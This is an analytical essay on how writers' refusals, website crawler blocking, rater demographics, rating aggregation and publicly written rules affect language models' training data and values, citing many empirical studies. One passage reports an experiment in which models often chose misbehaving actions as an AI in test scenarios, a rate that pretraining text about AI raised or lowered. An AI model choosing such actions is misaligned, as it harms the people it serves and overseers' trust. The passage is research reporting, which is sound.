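When the groups are the same size, each group's share of the remaining works depends only on the ratio of their consent rates. If a union covered 80% of both groups and refused, only 20,000 works would be left, but A would still have half of them. A union refusal changes the mix of text only if unions cover some groups better than others. Patchy coverage, as in the United States, could therefore distort a training set more than nearly universal coverage would.

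A developer can correct the shares by weighting. In the union case, it could train on each remaining work from A 3.5 times as often as on each work from B to bring A back to half (10,000 × 3.5 = 35,000). This much repetition does little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as useful as training on new text.

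But weighting can't recover the views of the people in A who refused if their views differ from those of the people who stayed. Suppose half of A's 50,000 works are critical of employers, and union members wrote 22,500 of the critical works and 17,500 of the others. After the union refuses, 2,500 critical works and 7,500 others remain. Weighting restores A to half of the training text, but only a quarter of A's text is now critical of employers. The developer could also weight the critical works more heavily if it knew which they were and how common they had been. It would have to do the same for every other opinion on which members and non-members differ.

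### How many websites block AI crawlers

Most of the evidence on real refusals comes from websites' robots.txt instructions to crawlers, so it measures the choices of publishers and other site owners, not those of the reporters or artists whose work appears on those sites.

The number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in 2023, after OpenAI announced how to block its training crawler, GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 web domains used in three public training datasets. In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler supplied about 1% of the datasets' tokens (words and word fragments). By April 2024, they supplied 5–7%. Among the largest sources, the figure rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among large news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

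More recent counts cover many more sites, most of them less prominent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. Only 4% of shopping sites blocked it, compared with more than 14% of news and politics sites.

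*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), the largest and newest count, gives much lower figures. In October 2026, it checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. National lists consist mostly of small sites, and in Lawenda's data the sites on a popularity ranking opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, so the lower figures don't mean that blocking has declined.

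Lawenda also worked out who had made the choice, by matching each site's file against the templates that web platforms use. A single setting at Shoptet, an e-commerce platform, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the line to its customers' files in August or September 2026. Shop owners can change it, but about 60% of the shops have it. Without that setting, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. When a provider leaves owners to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of its sites have one.

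So a site's "consent" often reflects a default its owner may never have seen. In the formula, a platform's default is much like a union's refusal, since one decision sets the consent rate for thousands of people. Shop owners didn't elect Shoptet to decide for them, but each can reverse its decision in a settings menu, which a screenwriter under a guild contract can't do.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher than these lists suggest. Lawenda took the sites from the Common Crawl archive, which supplies text for many training datasets and doesn't collect pages from sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.78% of the sites missing from the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it.

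### Which news outlets block

News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than other site owners do, though the counts depend heavily on which publishers are sampled. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports a count by BuzzStream, a marketing firm, in which 81% of leading American news sites and 77% of leading British ones blocked training crawlers. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, covers about 500 publishers and found that 38.1% blocked GPTBot and 50.9% blocked no AI crawler. Large publishers have technical staff, lawyers and something valuable to license, which probably explains much of the difference.

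Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared about 3,200 reputable news sites with about 500 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses outlets' accuracy and political leaning. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023.

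This gap may exaggerate how open the misinformation sites are. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also requested pages while identifying themselves as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, to see which servers would block the crawler regardless of robots.txt. 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites did. When they used a different Anthropic crawler name, the gap reappeared, with 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites blocking it.

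Blocking also varies with outlets' politics. Among 3,668 outlets that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked, 58.0% of those rated neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. If the three groups had each published the same amount of text and a developer obeyed every block, neutral outlets' share of the text it could use would fall from a third to 19%, while left-leaning outlets would have 37% and right-leaning outlets 44%.

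The difference between left and right depends on how researchers classify the sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted about 15,000 domains by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. On that measure, 7.3% of strongly left-wing and 7.0% of strongly right-wing domains blocked GPTBot, against 18.5% of those with a mixed audience. On both measures, sites in the political centre block more often than those at the edges. That pattern is new, because in September 2022 mixed and partisan domains blocked Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same low rate.

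Actual training data has changed much less than the invented calculation suggests. In FineWeb, a large English dataset made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise, and partisan sites may have published more. They report much larger increases when they compare the periods before and after 2023, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. They suggest that developers measure which sites block crawlers and adjust their sampling to compensate. This is the weighting described above, and it has the same limits.

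Union vetoes over training would probably have a similar effect. The NewsGuild's contracts are mostly at mainstream papers, such as the Miami Herald and The Seattle Times, and a hyperpartisan website is less likely to have a union that could refuse.

### How refused text gets into the data anyway

A refusal may come too late, because Common Crawl follows the robots.txt file in place when it visits and keeps what it has already collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that its makers selected for educational quality, and found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl's crawler from those pages.

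Other websites also republish text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, so even late refusals counted. Documents that shared 50 consecutive words with a New York Times article made up 0.354% of the original dataset and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the overlap survived, much of it in copies on other sites. Developers can also train a new model on text that an older model generated. Hutiri and colleagues point out that developers no longer need the original work at that stage, and that its owner can't trace it.

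Some publishers refuse only the developers that haven't paid. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Le Monde and others blocked rival developers' crawlers but allowed those of OpenAI, with which they had licensing deals. These publishers' text is missing from Common Crawl, but OpenAI still trains its models on it.

Publishers that refuse may also lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares large publishers that had blocked AI crawlers with others that did so later or never, using data up to May 2024. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Part of the drop could have been the loss of bot visits, but a panel that records American households' browsing showed a similar, though less precisely estimated, drop in human visits. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is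 that chatbots mentioned the publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

If that explanation is right, a publisher that blocks alone gives its rivals an advantage, and it should lose less if everyone blocks. This is one argument for refusing collectively. But competing publishers that agreed to block together could face the same competition-law problem as freelancers who boycott a developer.

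The estimate predates Google's AI summaries, which began to appear above ordinary search results in May 2024, so it may be a poor guide to what sites lose by blocking now.

### What a model can still do without the text

Fan and colleagues then trained models on the two versions of FineWeb-Edu. Each model was small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The filtered dataset had 8% fewer tokens, but each model was still trained on 100 billion tokens, so other text replaced the missing pages.

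On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 and the model trained on the filtered one averaged 42.8. To simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, the researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers and trained a third model, which scored 42.6. Differences this small are probably noise. The third model did no worse on questions about politics and recent changes in the world, presumably because so many other sites repeat the news.

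The filtered models did lose some specific knowledge. The model trained on everything correctly answered 28.9% of questions drawn from New York Times articles, compared with 27.5% for the filtered model, which also reproduced less of the newspaper's wording. The clearest loss was in medicine, where few other sites carry the research found on sites that block crawlers. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion. It scored 63.0 on a biomedical test when the added text included medical sites that block crawlers, and 61.4 when all of it was permitted text.

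A larger Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), found a bigger effect. Rights holders had asked for compensation, and the culture ministry wanted to know how much value their material added to a model. The National Library gave the researchers access to almost every book in Norwegian and most of the country's newspapers. They trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each and tested them on 28 tasks, from translation to common sense.

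A model trained on 82 billion words, including restricted books and newspapers, scored 6.73% higher overall than one trained on 40 billion words without them. The restricted material accounts for only part of this gain. Roughly 15 billion of the about 42 billion extra words were web text, code and other unrestricted sources, which the researchers added to keep the balance of languages the same.

They also gave the smaller-dataset model extra training on one kind of restricted material at a time. Newspapers raised its overall score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The comparison model had no extra training, so training on any additional text might have produced some of the gains. Fiction did poorly partly because none of the tests measured how well a model writes stories, and the model with extra fiction did write more varied text than the others.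 A scheme that paid authors according to these scores would give novelists nothing, which their union could reasonably call a fault in the scoring.

The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English, instead of training one from scratch. Adding the restricted material then raised the total score from 480.3 to 483.0, or about 0.6%. Mistral's makers haven't published their training data, so their model might already have learned from similar books, or a model that has trained on enough text of any kind may gain little from more. Either way, Norwegian authors have less leverage over a company that already has a good model than over one that is starting out.

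When the researchers reported their results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers under agreements that predated generative AI. The researchers removed about one billion words, which had made up only about 2.5% of the smaller dataset. They then trained new models on the rest and found that they performed about as well as before.

A developer could go further and use only text that anyone may legally reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tried this in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including old books, government documents, research papers and computer code. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens of this text and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which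 were trained on similar amounts of text with fewer restrictions on its sources. They were weaker on some tests of everyday reasoning, and well behind a newer model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Using openly licensed text is legally safer, but it isn't the same as asking for consent. Someone who put a research paper under an open licence in 2010 agreed to let anyone reuse it, but probably didn't foresee it being used to train a chatbot. Most people who wrote public-domain books are dead and can't be asked. A model built this way also learns little from living novelists, screenwriters and reporters, the writers who have unions.

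### How many people would have to refuse

The studies above mostly removed a small part of the text. In a "data strike", people would try to withhold enough of it to damage a company's product. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated this in *"Data Strikes"* (2019). They withdrew the ratings of different numbers of users from a film recommendation system and measured how much worse its suggestions became. Large strikes did serious damage, but small ones did little because the remaining users' ratings contained much of the same information.

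Vincent and Hecht later simulated people who gave their data to a competitor instead. In some cases, a small company with data from 20% of users got 80% of the way to the performance that everyone's data would allow. So in those cases, a strike by 80% of users would have left the original company with most of its advantage.

These simulations concern recommendations, not language models. For language models, a rough estimate is possible from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token:

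loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The paper's main model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If people withdraw part of that text and the developer can't replace it, the formula gives the following results.

| Text withdrawn | Tokens left | Predicted loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
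| None | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – |
| 10% | 1.26 trillion | 1.942 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.7 trillion | 1.972 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 0.14 trillion | 2.084 | 7.6% |

According to the same formula, the 1.8% increase from losing half the text would do as much harm as shrinking the model from 70 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But losing a tenth would only be like shrinking it to 59 billion, which a developer could make up for by training a somewhat larger model. The developer could also repeat the remaining text, so the real losses would probably be smaller than those in the table.

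No union is close to controlling a tenth of the text on the web. If 10,000 novelists had each written ten books of about 130,000 tokens, their work would total 13 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 1.4 trillion tokens in the example, and the largest models now train on many times more.

A small group could still have a noticeable effect if nobody else had written about the same things. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), though for a different purpose. When they removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the models learned very little about the subject, while their general abilities hardly changed. The medical result from Fan and colleagues also supports this, as does the Norwegian one, since far less text exists in Norwegian than in English.

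A union or association would therefore have the most leverage where its members produce nearly all the text on a subject or in a language. Authors in small languages and the editors who write Westlaw's headnotes might qualify. General news reporters probably wouldn't, because their work is so widely copied. Even then, a company could keep selling its current model throughout the dispute.

### Whether missing text changes a model's values

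All these results are about ability. A model could lose some medical knowledge and still give the same moral and political answers. Those answers could also shift without affecting its test scores, so the ten benchmarks that Fan and colleagues averaged wouldn't show that a model's answers had become more hostile to unions.

One score in the Norwegian study, for "fairness and truthfulness", comes a little closer to measuring a model's values. It combines a test for bias about race, religion, gender and similar traits with a test of whether the model repeats common misconceptions. Among the models trained from scratch, adding the restricted books and newspapers (with the other extra text) lowered this score from 53.5 to 51.0. Among those that started from Mistral, it rose from 51.3 to 54.6. With extra training on nonfiction it reached 56.5, and with fiction it fell to 48.0. The changes go in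 different directions and the score mixes prejudice with factual errors, so it is hard to say whether any of the models' values changed.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues tested directly whether training text changes a model's political leanings. They continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or social media posts, and measured how far each model agreed with 62 political statements. The models generally moved towards the leaning of the text, but most of the shifts were small. The extra text also changed how well the models recognised hate speech against different groups. For example, models trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting attacks on minorities.

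This is good evidence that pretraining text can affect values, but the change in the text was much larger than any refusal has produced so far. The extra text given to each model came entirely from one side, whereas the share of partisan text in FineWeb rose by about three percentage points in five years. Both models were also tiny compared with current ones, and neither had the post-training that chatbots receive.

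In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied a more recent model, OLMo 2, whose makers have published its training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the model's positions on policy questions tended to match the most common positions in the data. Because they didn't retrain any models, their study can't show that the text caused the model's positions.

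The strongest experiment tests how a model behaves as an AI, rather than its politics. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. They then gave each model situations in which an AI could behave well or badly and recorded which action it chose. The model with ordinary training data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding many synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well lowered this rate to 9%, while adding documents about AI behaving badly raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

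Researchers also tried removing discussion of AI from the training data, which is closer to what happens when writers refuse. The model then chose the bad action less often than with ordinary data, but adding good examples helped more. Screenwriters and novelists have written many of the best-known stories about dangerous machines, so a model might conceivably behave slightly better if their unions kept this work out of pretraining. But reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction would still describe the same machines.

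The experiment suggests that text on a particular subject can shape a model's conduct on that subject even if it makes up little of the training data. A union's refusal might therefore matter more for questions that its members write about unusually often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found differences of this kind between political sites in FineWeb. Strongly left-wing sites use "union" and "workers" in the same sentence unusually often, and they tend to use "immigrant" with "detention", while strongly right-wing sites tend to use it with "illegal". The study compared only the text and didn't train a model on either kind.

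None of these experiments varied the consent of a union. Fan and colleagues removed text according to the choices of website owners, the Norwegian researchers according to copyright status, and Feng and colleagues according to political leaning. To isolate the effect of workers' consent, researchers could train four models of the same size:

1. One trains on all the text.
2. One trains without the work of people whose union refuses.
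3. One trains without an equal amount of text chosen at random from the same kinds of work.
4. One trains without the refusers' work, but with weights that restore each group's original share.

The researchers would then ask all four models the same moral and political questions, before and after identical post-training. A difference between the second and third models would come from who refused, not from the amount of text lost. The fourth would show how much of that difference weighting can correct. The researchers would need to train each model several times, since two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

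Such an experiment would need a manageable amount of computing. Each of the Norwegian models trained from scratch took about 50,000 hours of processor time, and the models Fan and colleagues used were much smaller. It would be harder to find out which authors would refuse and which works are theirs. Unions and collecting societies such as ALCS have membership lists, so partnering with one of them would be the obvious way to start. The writers would have to agree beforehand to let researchers train on their work.

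## Experiments on raters: whose judgements shape a model's answers

Testing raters' influence takes fewer resources than testing the influence of pretraining text, because researchers can train copies of one finished model on different people's judgements. Earlier studies compared existing models with opinion polls.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded how likely each model was to pick each answer, and compared this with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their score works like this:

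match = average over all questions of 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the group's. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always answers "a great deal" is one step away from 30% of the group, two steps from 20% and three from 10%. W is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the match is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

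The table compares an OpenAI model that had only had pretraining with a later one that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

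The later model matched all these groups less well, but the match declined about twice as much for very conservative people as for liberals. The model with only pretraining was closer to people with low incomes, while the later model was closer to people with high incomes.

Much of the general fall came from the later model giving one answer a probability above 99% on most questions, whereas even people in the same party disagree with each other. Its answers resembled those of a population in which everyone held the most common liberal or moderate opinion.

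OpenAI's raters are an obvious possible cause of the liberal shift. An earlier OpenAI paper described a group of them as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. People over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues didn't vary the raters, and OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models. The two models in the table also differed in ways other than human feedback. AI21's model with human feedback still behaved much like the models without it, so such training doesn't always cause a liberal shift.

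### What newer models match

Later tests also found that models' answers vary less than people's opinions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four answers to each. The answers expressed different values, such as whether they were secular or religious, and whether they emphasised self-expression or economic and physical security.

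In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The groups that models match worst can also differ between tests. *Population Fidelity* (2026), which compares models with survey answers from several countries, reports average scores of about 0.31 for its two oldest age groups and 0.21 for its two youngest. Santurkar and colleagues found the reverse for older Americans, though the newer study had little data on its oldest group.

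### Changing who does the rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested raters' influence directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers used a model without safety training so that some answers would be objectionable.

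Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed widely.

The researchers then trained copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's did. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6 points.

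This is good evidence that raters' identity can change a model, at least on subjects where groups disagree, but it doesn't establish which model is better. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored all the answers. Its scores agreed with those of human experts in 85% of cases, but the groups disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware. Black users might find a model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini's scores suggest.

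Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected the ratings and trained models on them. Each of these choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

| What changed | Comparison | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women instead of men | 3.5 points |
| Rating scale | Five points instead of two | 4.4 points |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating instead of taking a majority vote | 8.4 points |
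| Training method | DPO instead of GRPO | 13.9 points |

DPO adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. On emotional awareness, DPO's advantage over GRPO was 5.5 points, and the gap between liberal and conservative raters was 4.9, so technical choices don't always matter much more than who the raters are.

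The comparison also exaggerates the effect of a realistic change in recruitment, because it replaces all the men with women. If the effect is proportional, a developer that raised women's share of its raters from 50% to 70% would reduce toxicity by only 0.7 points (20% of 3.5).

Hiring raters from a particular population may not make a model match that population better. In *Population Fidelity*, further training on German data improved models' match with population groups in 42.5% of comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. The results for Mexican data were similar. Even for Germans, the German data improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

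### How a 60% majority becomes almost everyone

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about assisted dying, and 60 prefer answer A. If the developer takes a majority vote, it records A as the winner, and the other 40 raters have no effect on this comparison.

The minority can also disappear if the developer keeps every rating. By the usual formula, a reward model fitted to these choices would score A only about 0.41 points higher than B, so it still contains the information that raters were divided. What the chatbot then learns depends on the penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B beforehand, and training reaches the best balance between score and penalty, the result is:

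odds of giving A = (60 ÷ 40)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty (β) | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |

DPO optimises the same balance, and developers often set its β at around 0.1. At that setting, a model trained on a 60% majority behaves almost like one trained on a unanimous vote. This could explain some of the certainty that Santurkar and colleagues observed.

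Always giving A is still defensible. If users are split the same way as the raters, 60% of them get the answer they prefer. A model that gave A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would represent the raters' opinions more accurately, but only 52% of users would get their preferred answer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Majority rule is harder to defend when the same people are in the minority on every question, or when a third answer, such as one explaining both positions, would have satisfied nearly everybody.

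In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, training reduced toxicity most when the data kept raters' disagreements. At least two raters judged each answer, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained copy of the model, while training on the majority vote reduced it by 15.8. Training only on the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9, presumably in part because few answers were left.

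The majority-vote model also had fewer ratings to learn from than the model trained on all of them, but this can't be the whole explanation. Averaging also left one rating per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, nearly as much as keeping every rating. An average keeps some of the minority's opinion, because two raters who find an answer very toxic raise it even if three others find the answer harmless.

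### The answers raters choose between

Raters can only choose among the answers the developer shows them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater has to pick one of those, and the developer never learns what the rater wanted.

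In the researchers' tests, models could express values that they seldom expressed unprompted. When models wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four responses that "represent diverse values". For answers that emphasised economic and physical security, it rose from 30% to 53%.

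A varied group of raters doesn't solve this problem. In PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their own conversations with 21 models. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open dataset of its kind before their own. Yet standard training methods could hardly learn traditional or security-minded preferences from it, because the models' answers were too alike. The methods did much better with answers that a single model wrote when asked for diverse values.

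Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries they had surveyed. They balanced the sample by age, gender and ethnicity, and raters explained their choice in writing in 44% of cases. A developer could use these explanations to tell whether raters disagreed because of their values or because some preferred shorter paragraphs.

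Raters can easily reward style. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised models, found that people consistently preferred models trained on human preferences. But these models wrote longer answers, and their advantage shrank substantially once the researchers accounted for length. Training exaggerated whatever traits people rewarded. After length, the best predictor of a high rating was how specific the answer was. Much of what raters teach a model may therefore have little to do with moral or political values.

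### Rules written by the public

Developers can also ask people outside the company what the rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but who all had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, which left 275.

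They then chose rules that had support across groups with different views. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each proposal's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A rule supported by everyone in the large group and 60% of the small group has 87% support overall, but it scores only 0.60 and fails. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is broadly right, although the formula gives a sizeable minority much more protection than an ordinary vote would.

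About half the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in the rules Anthropic was then using for its Claude models. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. They also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each set of rules and kept everything else the same. Their experiment comes much closer to testing rater instructions than the one by Ali and colleagues, who gave all participants the same definitions.

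- The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.
- The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.
- Its political leanings were no different. It matched every political group two to three points less well, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion.
- It was more willing to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

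Changing the rules changed the model's behaviour but didn't move it towards the left or right. This is to be expected, because the scoring formula excludes any rule that one of the two camps mostly rejects. The researchers made many decisions themselves, such as where to put the cut-off and which proposals to merge. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

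OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, rather than commenting directly on the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

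Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided internally which to adopt. One change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI did not adopt two other preferences with substantial support, which were to allow political content tailored to particular groups and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI's October Model Spec (2025) still barred both, though the company said it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings.

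OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because its participants ranked answers to individual prompts without necessarily considering what might happen if millions of people could generate targeted propaganda. But the participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't confirm that OpenAI had understood their views or object to what it left out.

The effect on ChatGPT's behaviour is unknown. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the project with "several other improvements" to the Model Spec in September 2025, but the company hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without those changes. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested several GPT-5 models against criteria that participants had written or rated. The models typically met about two of the four main criteria for each prompt. They differed in many other ways, so the scores can't isolate the effect of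 public input.

*CoVal* also shows how a summary can remove disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset includes both criteria, but the four-point summary omits them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects their participants' dominant views.

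### When an AI model does the rating

Huang and colleagues trained their models with Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model compares two answers using a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choice replaces a human rater's. They used AI feedback to train both models to avoid harm, but still used human ratings to train them to be helpful.

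*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than raters' opaque choices. This is an advantage if the model follows the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on written principles follows individual ones.

Developers don't publish how much of their post-training still depends on human ratings, and the share probably varies by subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to decide what counts as a tactful reply to a grieving user. Where AI feedback replaces raters, influence over the model's values moves to the people who write the principles guiding that feedback. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

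Earlier raters may keep some influence even then. OpenAI acknowledges that the model it used to apply the Model Spec had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. A rater who left years ago could still slightly affect how an AI judge understands a word like "respectful".

An AI judge is a poor substitute for a varied group of people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) told AI judges to rate text as a member of a particular demographic group would. This shifted the ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference from the average for only 5 of 11 group profiles. The instruction mostly raised or lowered all the ratings, whichever group it named. Reward models are even harder to steer this way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tried prompts for 180 demographic groups and found almost no statistically significant effects.

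### Contract terms that could change a model's values

No experiment has tested a union contract for raters, but these results suggest which terms would matter most.

- A say over instructions and written principles could have the largest effect, because it applies to every rater and can also reach an AI judge. The evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by changing its rules, but no study here gave different instructions to similar groups of raters.
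- A rule on disagreement could require the developer to keep every rating, or to report how often raters were split. The experiment by Ali and colleagues supports this, at least for toxicity. To protect minorities fully, the rule would also have to cover the later training, where a 60% majority can become 98%.
- Raters could ask for more varied answers to compare, or for the right to reject all of them and write their own. This would cost the developer little, and without it other reforms may achieve nothing.
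- Recruitment terms would probably have a small effect, mostly on subjects where groups disagree. A union might also be reluctant to ask for them, since a quota could cost some of its current members their jobs.

Higher pay and longer notice probably wouldn't change a model's values directly. A rater who gets $25 an hour instead of $16 still applies the same guide to the same pairs of answers. Higher pay could have an indirect effect if it attracted different people, but the mix of raters seems to matter little. More time per task might have a larger effect, because a rater in a hurry may reward an answer for being long and detailed without checking whether it is true.

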